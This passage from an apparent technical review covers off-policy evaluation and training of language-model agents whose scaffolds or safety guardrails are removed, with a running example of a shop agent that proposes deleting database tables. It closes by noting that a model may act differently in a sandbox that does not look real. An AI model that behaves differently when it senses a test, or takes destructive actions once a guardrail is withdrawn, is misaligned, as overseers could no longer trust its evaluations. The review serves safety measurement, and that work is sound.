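That advice fits problems where a wrong action does little harm, such as mislabeling an image. With $\kappa = 1\%$ and a possible loss of 100, the permitted actions could still lose the shop 1 per session on average, as much as it earns from a completed task. Assuming the lowest possible reward for unsupported actions is less efficient but safer for the shop.

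A developer who can collect new data can test the actions that the log covers poorly. In *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support*, Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues (2021) use the log for actions it covers well and try out the others. In a simulation with 20 actions, 12 of them well covered, their best method needed about 20% as many trials as a learner that ignored the log. It also made fewer errors than policy restriction on three classification datasets. The simulation favored the method, because it gave the learner nearly correct reward estimates for the covered actions and assumed a simple linear relation between situation and reward. The idea still suits the shop well, because the developer can rely on the log for ordinary repairs and use a sandbox to try the deletions that the guardrail blocked.

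### How accurate the estimates are for language models

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) tested these estimators on single replies to 4,961 questions. The logged replies came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and the targets included a larger model, a changed prompt and a deliberately unhelpful policy. A standard form of IPS put only 38% of pairs of policies in the right order, below the 50% expected by chance. Evening out the weights raised the effective sample size from below 1% to above 80% for the changed policies, but the share of pairs in the right order rose only to 47%. The log still contained few of the replies those policies would typically give.

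The probabilities were unreliable too. One of the targets was the logging model itself with the same prompt, so every weight should have been 1 and the effective sample size should have been 100%. It was 26%, because the probabilities that Landesberg and Narayan recomputed from the text didn't match. They suspect differences in how the software splits text into tokens, among other causes.

When each target policy generated new replies and a calibrated model graded them, the grades ordered 94% of the pairs correctly. Adding the logged data through a doubly robust estimator did not improve this result. For single replies, then, running the new model works better than reweighting the old model's output.

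Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, tested agents that answer questions, run science experiments, do household tasks and shop in text-based environments. For each agent, they created weaker versions that took a random action at 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of steps, then checked whether each estimator ranked the versions correctly. A rank correlation of +1 means the order is correct, and −1 means it is reversed.

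| Estimator | Average rank correlation | Lowest of six tests |
|---|---|---|
| IPS over whole sessions | −0.61 | −0.90 |
| IPS divided by the sum of the weights | +0.48 | 0.00 |
| Doubly robust | −0.15 | −0.90 |
| Learned $Q$ estimates | +0.10 | −0.21 |
| Simulated environment (their method) | +0.82 | +0.67 |

The sessions' weights spanned 16 to 30 orders of magnitude, and Liu and colleagues attribute some of the positive correlations in the second row to numerical rounding. Their own method trains a model of the environment on the log and lets the new agent act inside it. It was the only method that ranked the versions reasonably well in all six tests, although five of them compared only five versions.

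The simulated environment did not accurately predict the agents' success rates. In one of the household tests, the best version succeeded 25% of the time and the fully random one never did, but the simulated environment predicted 79% and 78%. A good ranking isn't enough for someone deciding whether an agent is safe enough to run alone, because they need its actual success rate.

The household tests also show how a scaffold can obscure an action's probability. At one point the model wrote "go to garbagecan 1.", which wasn't an available command because it was already there. The scaffold looked for the permitted command with the most words in common and executed "go to cabinet 1". The probability of that action is the total probability of all the texts the scaffold would have turned into it, and nobody can list them all. Liu and colleagues had to approximate the action's probability with the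 model's probability of writing the executed command.

A simpler shortcut is *replay*, which substitutes one model's recorded output for another's and assumes that the rest of the session stays the same. Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Replay Gap*, tested this assumption with two coding models of 4 and 14 billion parameters. She rebuilt recorded sessions up to a certain point, then had both the other model and, for comparison, the original model continue from there. When the larger model took over early, 3% of the later states in the recording matched the new run, compared with 27% when the original small model continued.

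She then used each model's own recorded runs to predict the outcome of switching. This replay missed all three successes and predicted two that didn't occur. These are only five cases, and the models alone solved at most 3% of the tasks, but the mismatch between states was clear in about 900 runs. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026), a review of agent evaluation, concludes that evaluators should take outcomes from sessions that actually ran, unless someone has validated replay for the component in question.

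The results are better when the new model runs for only one turn. OpenAI takes recent conversations and replaces the old model's reply with one from a new model. According to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), this method correctly predicted whether a kind of misbehavior would become more or less common in 92% of cases where its rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The Daily Pac's *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026) reports that the predicted rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5, and by a factor of about 10 in the worst cases. Differences between the simulated and real environments caused more error than using conversations with an older model.

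This is probably the most useful method for a company that keeps its scaffold. It is incomplete for the bare agent because every recorded conversation starts from a state that the scaffold allowed. In the shop, the method can show how often the successor proposes a deletion, but none of its starting points comes after a table has been lost.

Reweighting may still be useful when the old and new models are nearly the same. *DARE* (2026) uses it during training to estimate the difficulty of math problems from up to eight stored attempts each. It accepts an estimate only if the effective sample size is at least 3, and otherwise uses a separate predictor. In a test on 200 problems with that threshold, 89% of the estimates passed and the average error was 0.19. An error of that size may be acceptable for choosing practice problems, but not for measuring a 2% risk of deletion.

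### What to record

*Proactive Service Agents* lists what reweighting needs from a log, including complete records of actions, their probabilities and their outcomes, with no unrecorded influence on the agent's choices. The developer should store the probabilities when the model acts, since recomputing them later was unreliable even for an identical model. The model also has to choose with some randomness, because if it always picks its most likely action, every other action has a logged probability of zero, and reweighting can't estimate how an agent that takes those actions would perform.

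For a guardrail, the developer should keep the full log described earlier and add the rule behind each decision and the rule's version. This also simplifies the probabilities, because a command that the guardrail let through unchanged has the same outcome it would have had without the guardrail, and the right probability to use is the model's own probability of proposing it. Steps with such commands give the covered part of the successor's value, and the blocked proposals, weighted in the same way, show how much is uncovered. If the successor proposes deletions as often as its predecessor did, this gives the correct result for the tempting state, where the questions contribute 0.5 and the other half is unknown. The recorded rule then indicates how bad that half could be, since the lower bound is much worse for a proposal blocked by a rule against deleting tables than for one blocked by a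 rule about file names.

To fill the gap, the developer has to run some of the blocked commands in a sandbox. A session can be rebuilt there very accurately from its record. When Gonuguntla reran 11,702 recorded commands, 99.99% returned the same status code. If sandbox runs are expensive, the developer can relax the guardrail at random with a known probability. A command that had a 20% chance of running counts five times in the estimate, and the developer can give the most worrying kinds of command a higher chance.

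Suppose the developer tries 100 of the uncovered cases from the earlier example. Ten of them lose a table at a cost of 100, and the rest earn 0.8 on average. The uncovered part is then worth about −9.3 per case, and the successor's overall value is

$$0.76 + 0.05 \times (-9.28) \approx 0.30.$$

With only ten losses, the true value could be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.55. That range is wide, but much narrower than −4.24 to 0.81, and it shows that the shop would lose a large part of the agent's value if it removed the guardrail.

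These trials cover only commands that the predecessor proposed. If the successor has learned to empty the table with a script, the trials will miss it because the log contains no blocked proposal of that kind. To find such cases, the developer has to run the successor itself in the sandbox without the guardrail.

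## Withdrawing support during training and testing for dependence

Running the successor in a sandbox without its scaffold shows how well it does alone, but not whether training made it more dependent on the scaffold, because the old model's performance may have dropped just as much without it. To find out, a developer can run both models on the same tasks, with and without the scaffold.

### Reading dependence from four scores

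As before, a model's scaffold dependence is $D(\theta) = J(\theta, H) - J(\theta, H')$. The test compares the old model's $D(\theta)$ with the successor's $D(\theta')$. The table gives invented scores for the shop's old model and three possible successors, with and without retries.

| Model | With retries | Without retries | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 80% | 50% | 30 points |
| Successor A | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
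| Successor B | 65% | 55% | 10 points |
| Successor C | 95% | 60% | 35 points |

Successors A and B are equally dependent, but B is less dependent than the old model mostly because it does worse with retries. Successor C is more dependent than the old model but scores better both with and without retries. An operator who plans to turn retries off should pick A, and one who will keep them should pick C, so the developer should report all four scores, not just the change in dependence.

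The change in dependence is also hard to measure precisely, because it combines the errors of four scores. With 500 tasks and success rates near 50%, each score has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the change is about 4.5 points. Using the same tasks in all four runs usually reduces that standard error, since a hard task tends to be hard in every condition.

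Success rates leave out much of what a scaffold does. For a guardrail, the developer should also count how many proposed actions it blocks per task. Suppose that in 200 sessions where deleting a table is tempting, the guardrail blocks 100 deletions by the old model but only 10 by its successor. Neither model loses a table while the guardrail is on. With it off, we'd expect the old model to lose about 100 tables and the successor about 10. The developer can see this risk from the count before removing the guardrail, though the count misses deletions in a form that the guardrail doesn't recognize.

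For retries, the equivalent measure is success on the first attempt. When testing the agent on an unfamiliar tool format, the developer should count malformed calls, because these can hide dangerous proposals. It also helps to plant an error in the agent's work, such as a wrong edit, and record how often the agent notices and repairs it.

### How small mistakes add up

Recovery matters because an agent without its scaffold soon reaches situations that the log doesn't cover. Suppose a successor that imitates the log has a probability $\varepsilon$ of making a mistake at each step, as long as the situation is familiar. In the worst case, one mistake leads somewhere so unfamiliar that every later step goes wrong too. In a session of $T$ steps, a mistake at the first step then spoils $T$ steps, a mistake at the next spoils $T-1$, and so on. The expected number of bad steps is at most

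$$\varepsilon\,\bigl(T + (T-1) + \dots + 1\bigr) = \frac{\varepsilon\,T(T+1)}{2}.$$

With a 1% chance of a mistake at each step, the worst case is about 13 bad steps in a session of 50 and about 50 in a session of 100. An agent that recovered immediately from each mistake would average $\varepsilon T$ bad steps, which is 0.5 in a session of 50 and 1 in a session of 100. The number of bad steps therefore grows with the square of the session's length in the worst case, but in proportion to the length with immediate recovery. Retries hide this difference by restarting sessions that have gone wrong.

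Coding agents do drift in this way. Lauffer's *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections* compared sessions by an expert model with sessions by students trained to imitate it. At each turn, another model converted the text of each session so far into a list of numbers, and the study measured the distance between the lists. That distance grew steadily over the session, by about the same amount for students with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Separate samples of the expert's own sessions stayed close together, so the drift wasn't just ordinary variation.

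### Corrections in situations the student reaches

The standard remedy is *DAgger* (short for Dataset Aggregation), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed in 2011. The student acts, and a teacher labels each situation the student reaches with the action the teacher would have taken. The trainer adds these examples to the dataset, retrains the student and repeats the process. In early rounds the teacher also takes some of the actions itself, so in round $i$ the acting policy is the mixture

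$$\mu_i = \beta_i\,\pi_{\text{teacher}} + (1-\beta_i)\,\pi_{\text{student}},$$

with $\beta_i$ falling towards zero. The original theory shows that this reduces the worst-case growth in errors from quadratic to linear. It helps most when mistakes can be repaired. If the agent has deleted the only copy of a table, the teacher can't demonstrate how to get it back.

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, applied this to software repair. At each turn, a random draw determined whether the student or a 30-billion-parameter teacher acted, and the student always trained on the teacher's answer. In a variant, the student worked alone up to some point and then the teacher finished. The table shows the share of 466 SWE-bench Verified tasks that each student solved by itself.

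| Training | 4-billion student | 8-billion student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| GRPO | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Imitation of the teacher's own sessions | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Turns mixed at random (DAgger) | 27.3% | 29.8% |

In on-policy distillation, the student acts alone throughout and the teacher scores the student's tokens. This requires access to the teacher's probabilities, which companies often don't provide for commercial models. Training also starts slowly, because a weak student's early sessions go badly wrong and the teacher ends up scoring situations the student can't recover from.

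The smaller DAgger student solved about 18 more tasks than the one trained by distillation. The margin is small, but the larger student improved by a similar amount. The GRPO result is a poor guide to reinforcement learning in general, because that student trained on only 293 tasks, against 2,338 for the others. Li, Qiang and colleagues also measured how far the smaller student's predictions were from the teacher's in situations the student had reached. With plain imitation, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 and then rose to 0.126. With DAgger it stayed near 0.10, as the theory predicts.

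*Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025), the source of Lauffer's measurements, uses a simpler version. The student starts a session, the expert takes over partway and finishes it, and the trainer discards sessions that fail the unit tests. The student learns only from the expert's part, because training on the student's own part made it worse. According to Lauffer, mixing these corrected sessions with ordinary expert sessions gave the best results.

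The 32-billion-parameter student did worse after training on its own complete sessions, even though all had passed the tests. Some contained bad habits, such as repeating an action or reading files for no reason, and simple filters for these habits were essential to stable training. Training on logs of successful sessions is therefore risky even when the tests are accurate.

A developer preparing a successor to work without a scaffold should collect the successor's sessions without that scaffold, since those are the situations it will have to handle. Yu and colleagues similarly avoided the harm caused by full expert trajectories by correcting single turns in the student's own attempts. But if the teacher can still see a directory listing that the student has lost, its corrections bring back the imitation gap.

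### Harness-S: other scaffolds for the hardest tasks

*Harness-S* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) uses modified scaffolds to train an agent to do better in the original one, a basic scaffold called DeepSeek Harness. A language model examines the agent's failures, groups them by cause and writes variants of the scaffold that each address a few causes. All working variants go into a pool, which stays fixed while the agent trains.

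Training then proceeds as follows:

1. The model attempts a task eight times in the original scaffold.
2. If at least one attempt succeeds, the trainer uses the group for GRPO as usual.
3. If all eight fail, several language models vote on which eight variants are most likely to help. The model makes one new attempt in each, and these replace the failed group.
4. From time to time, a language model updates its notes on when each variant helps, because that changes as the policy learns.

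When all eight attempts in a group fail, they get the same reward, so GRPO has no learning signal. If one attempt in a second group of eight succeeds, the average reward is 1/8 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the success has an advantage of about +2.6 and each failure about −0.4. On the AppWorld benchmark, between 46% and 67% of these second groups contained a success, depending on the stage of training.

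Zhang, Jiao and colleagues tested the trained models in the original scaffold. The table shows average success for Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, at using apps (AppWorld), repairing software (SWE-Gym) and working with databases (DBBench).

| Training | AppWorld | SWE-Gym | DBBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9% | 17.5% | 56.9% |
| GRPO | 49.0% | 22.5% | 64.0% |
| GRPO, with failed groups retried in the original scaffold | 51.9% | 23.3% | 64.7% |
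| GRPO in a fixed mixture with Claude Code | 46.7% | 23.3% | 62.8% |
| GRPO in a fixed mixture with four variants | 47.8% | 24.4% | 61.9% |
| Harness-S | 56.9% | 28.8% | 71.0% |

The extra attempts explain only a small part of the gain, since retrying failed groups in the original scaffold added much less. The fixed mixtures did worse than ordinary GRPO on AppWorld and DBBench, though slightly better on SWE-Gym. So scaffold variety alone doesn't guarantee better performance in a particular scaffold. It seems to help more when the developer reserves it for tasks the model can't otherwise solve.

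They also published all four scores from a removal test on AppWorld. In this test, the support is the variant that the voting models rank highest for each task, and removing it means returning to the original scaffold.

| | Original scaffold | Best-ranked variant | Advantage of the variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.9% | 45.4% | 13.5 points |
| After training | 56.9% | 61.5% | 4.6 points |

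The advantage shrank by two thirds while both scores rose, so the model didn't become less dependent by getting worse with support. Higher scores leave less room for help, but that doesn't account for the whole change, because the best-ranked variant multiplied the odds of success by 1.77 before training and by only 1.21 afterwards.

The test doesn't show how much of the change is due to this method, because the main results don't include the GRPO-trained model's score with the best-ranked variants. That model's dependence may have fallen too. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues found that a variant's advantage can turn into a disadvantage as the policy learns. The original scaffold still provides prompts and tools, so the scores don't show how the model would do with a bare API.

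The model's habits also changed, according to a language model that labeled the AppWorld sessions. After Harness-S training, the agent read an interface's description before first using it in 68% of sessions, up from 23%, compared with 38% after ordinary GRPO training. It checked the result of its last change in 69% of sessions both before and after Harness-S training, but in only 57% after GRPO. Because GRPO still raised the success rate, that measure alone would not have shown the decline in checking.

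### Skills that disappear before deployment

Other methods add text to the prompt during training without changing the scaffold's code. The text may be a hint for one problem or a *skill*, a short piece of advice drawn from earlier attempts. The developer removes the text before deployment.

*PATS* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the collection of skills to the student's progress. After each batch, a frozen language model compares successful and failed attempts. It adds advice for types of task where success is rare, revises it as success becomes more common, and cuts it once the student succeeds reliably. *SkillScaffold* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has the student write its own skills. It scores each skill on whether adding it to the prompt makes recorded successes more probable and recorded failures less probable, and uses the best-scoring skill only if its score is above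 zero.

Both papers also retested models from other methods, SkillRL and Evolving-RL, which normally keep their skills in use. The tests used a simulated online store (WebShop) and household tasks in a text game (ALFWorld).

| Method | Model size | Test | With skills | Without skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PATS | 1.5 billion | ALFWorld | 79.1% | 80.7% |
| PATS | 7 billion | ALFWorld | 90.0% | 89.3% |
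| SkillRL | 1.5 billion | ALFWorld | 71.9% | 47.4% |
| SkillRL | 7 billion | ALFWorld | 91.4% | 84.8% |
| Evolving-RL | 8 billion | ALFWorld | 74.8% | 77.0% |
| Evolving-RL | 8 billion | WebShop | 41.8% | 27.7% |

The small SkillRL model lost a third of its success rate when its skills were removed, while the PATS models lost almost nothing. Evolving-RL lost a third of its success rate on the store tasks and none on the household tasks, so a developer can't assume that the result of a dependence test on one kind of task holds for another.

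Without skills, the small PATS model also beat one trained with GRPO, which scored 67.9%. Nearly half of that advantage came from a round of supervised training before reinforcement learning. A model given the same supervised training but no skills during reinforcement learning scored 73.6%.

Shi, Ma and colleagues used a finer measure of dependence in a separate small experiment. They took 24 successful responses that the untrained model had written with skills in its prompt. They then measured how much less probable a trained model found these responses without the skills:

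$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl[\log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, z, y_{<i}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\Bigr],$$

where $z$ is the text of the skills and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ are the tokens of the responses. A model that had fully internalized the skills would have a gap of zero. After 50 steps of training with skills, the gap had fallen by 38.3%.

The gap could also shrink because a model gets worse at using the skills, so the success rates matter too. When tested without skills, the model trained with them succeeded in 23.0% of attempts, compared with 17.7% for a model trained without them. Restoring the skills raised the first model's success rate to 34.4%, which means it still needed them in the prompt to get much of their benefit. The test covered only two games, and the two success rates without skills each varied by more than 6 points between runs.

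In the shop, the rule against deletion gave the old model a gap of 0.64 for asking the user first. If the successor asked 99% of the time with the rule and 90% without it, the gap would be about 0.10.

To test whether a model had internalized skills, Zhong and colleagues took training tasks on which skills had helped an early version and gave them to a later version without skills. The later version's success rate was 17 to 65 percentage points higher than the early version's without skills across four benchmarks, though on WebShop the uncertainty range extended down to zero. Practice alone could have produced part of this gain, since the model kept training on tasks of the same kind. Some improvement was also likely by chance, because the early version had tended to fail the selected tasks. Comparing the model with a second one trained equally long without skills would show how much the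 skills contributed.

### How much help is too much

Help can also be too strong to teach anything. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, a group of $G$ attempts contains both successes and failures with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^G - p^G.$$

If each of eight attempts succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that they include both successes and failures, which GRPO needs in order to learn from them, is 99% at $p = 0.5$ but only 34% at $p = 0.05$ or $p = 0.95$. A hint that makes success nearly certain is as uninformative for GRPO as giving no hint on a task the model almost always fails.

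*AutoScaffold* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) keeps help between these extremes. Every ten training steps, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reads the student's attempts, works out why it fails and writes advice for each type of task. The system first tests new advice on held-out tasks, and shows advice to at most half of the groups. On ALFWorld, a student with 1.5 billion parameters scored 93.9% without advice at test time. When every group could receive advice during training, it scored only 86.0%, slightly below the 86.7% that an earlier paper reported for training without advice. Zhang, Hu and colleagues attribute the lower score to the student never having to practice without advice.

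This supports including the shop's rule against deletion in only some of the training examples. PATS shows that another approach can work, because its student saw the current skills in every attempt and still did well without them. However, the skills it was shown shrank as it improved, whereas a company's system prompt stays the same length in every session.

Fixed advice did badly in the same experiment. The student scored 78.6% when a published collection of skills was used unchanged throughout training. It scored 79.8% when new advice was added to training without the held-out check.

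### Why answers reached with help should earn less

A student that earns the same reward with and without help has little reason to learn to work alone. Suppose a session ends with a single reward. The student succeeds alone with probability $p$ and earns 1. If it fails, it gets help, succeeds with probability $q$ and earns $r$. Its expected reward is

$$p + (1-p)\,q\,r,$$

which rises by $1 - qr$ for each unit of improvement in $p$. If help works 90% of the time and assisted successes earn full reward, raising $p$ by 10 percentage points adds only 0.01 to the expected reward. If assisted successes earn half, the same improvement adds 0.055. Paying nothing for them would add 0.1, but the student would then learn nothing from problems it can solve only with help.

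*SocraticPO* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with science questions. A 4-billion-parameter student model answered first, and if it was wrong, a 27-billion-parameter teacher model explained the mistake and let it try again. A correct answer after help earned the average reward of all earlier attempts in the batch. For example, if 60 of 100 first answers are right, the average is 0.6, so each correct second answer earns 0.6. If 20 of the 40 second answers are right, the average over all 140 attempts falls to 0.51, so each correct third answer earns 0.51.

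With this rule, average accuracy was 0.762, against 0.739 for ordinary reinforcement learning. When assisted answers earned full reward, accuracy fell to 0.706, which was worse than training without a teacher. The student had quickly become better at answering with help, but little of that improvement carried over to answering alone. Multiplying the reward by a fixed 0.8 for each round of help gave 0.726, still below ordinary training. The size of the reduction evidently matters, but these experiments don't show what size would suit an agent.

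Harness-S gives full reward for success in a modified scaffold, and this doesn't seem to cause harm. The likely reason is that it offers support only when every unaided attempt has failed, so no group contains both assisted and unaided successes. *Scaf-GRPO* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) follows a similar rule for math problems. The student model gets a hint only if all its attempts fail. The first hint is a relevant concept, followed if necessary by a plan and then a concrete step. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 50.9% on seven benchmarks, compared with 45.2% for GRPO.

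A guardrail in the shop blocks a bad proposal after the agent makes it, much as the teacher steps in after a wrong answer. Penalizing the agent for each block therefore works like giving a lower reward for assisted answers.

### What these methods need that a log doesn't have

| Method | Where the student practices | Who provides the help |
|---|---|---|
| DAgger for agents | Working copies of software projects | A stronger model that gives an action at every step |
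| On-policy expert corrections | Working copies of software projects | A stronger model that finishes the session |
| Harness-S | Test versions of apps, databases and software projects | Language models that write and choose scaffolds |
| PATS | Simulated homes, an online store and search tasks | A language model that edits the skills |
| SkillScaffold | Simulated homes, a store, science experiments and customer service | The student itself |
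| AutoScaffold | A simulated home, search tasks, math problems and processor code | GPT-5.5 |
| SocraticPO | Questions with known answers | A stronger model or a copy of the student |

All of these methods need new attempts by the student, and most need an environment that responds to them. A stored deployment log doesn't contain the results of new commands or corrections for mistakes the predecessor never made. It can still supply realistic tasks and starting points, and a full log shows where the scaffold intervened. The shop's developer could rebuild the 200 tempting sessions in a sandbox and have the successor practice there.

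A developer can make some of the measurements without an environment, using the log and the model's weights to compute how much the scaffold's text changes the probability of each recorded action, as in the PATS experiment. A large change at the steps where the agent asked for permission would be an early sign, before any removal test, that this behavior may depend on the scaffold. Finding only a small change would give limited reassurance, because the log contains only situations that the agent reached with its scaffold.

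Even with a good environment and teacher, some dependence may remain because the student is too small to do the scaffold's work, as with Gai and colleagues' searches.

### Task success is not safety

Experiments with all of these methods measured task success, along with measures such as token use and code speed. None of the results described here include counts of blocked proposals or destructive actions after the support was removed. The closest result comes from SkillScaffold's customer service benchmark, where the agent has to follow a company's rules while helping customers. Without skills, SkillScaffold's student succeeded in 63.4% of cases, compared with 60.0% for GRPO, but that score doesn't separate broken rules from other failures.

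The direct evidence on withdrawing a safety measure comes from games, where agents that gradually lost their shield committed very few violations. For the shop, a developer could withdraw the guardrail in a sandbox as lost tables became rare, penalizing the agent for each blocked proposal and much more heavily for each lost table. Nobody seems to have tested this combination on a language-model agent.

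Testing the result would take many sessions, because the failures that matter are rare. To be 95% confident that the successor deletes the table in fewer than 1% of tempting sessions, the developer needs about 300 such sessions with no deletions, or about 3,000 for a threshold of 0.1%. The sandbox also has to look real, or the model may behave differently in it, as Cursor's model sometimes did.
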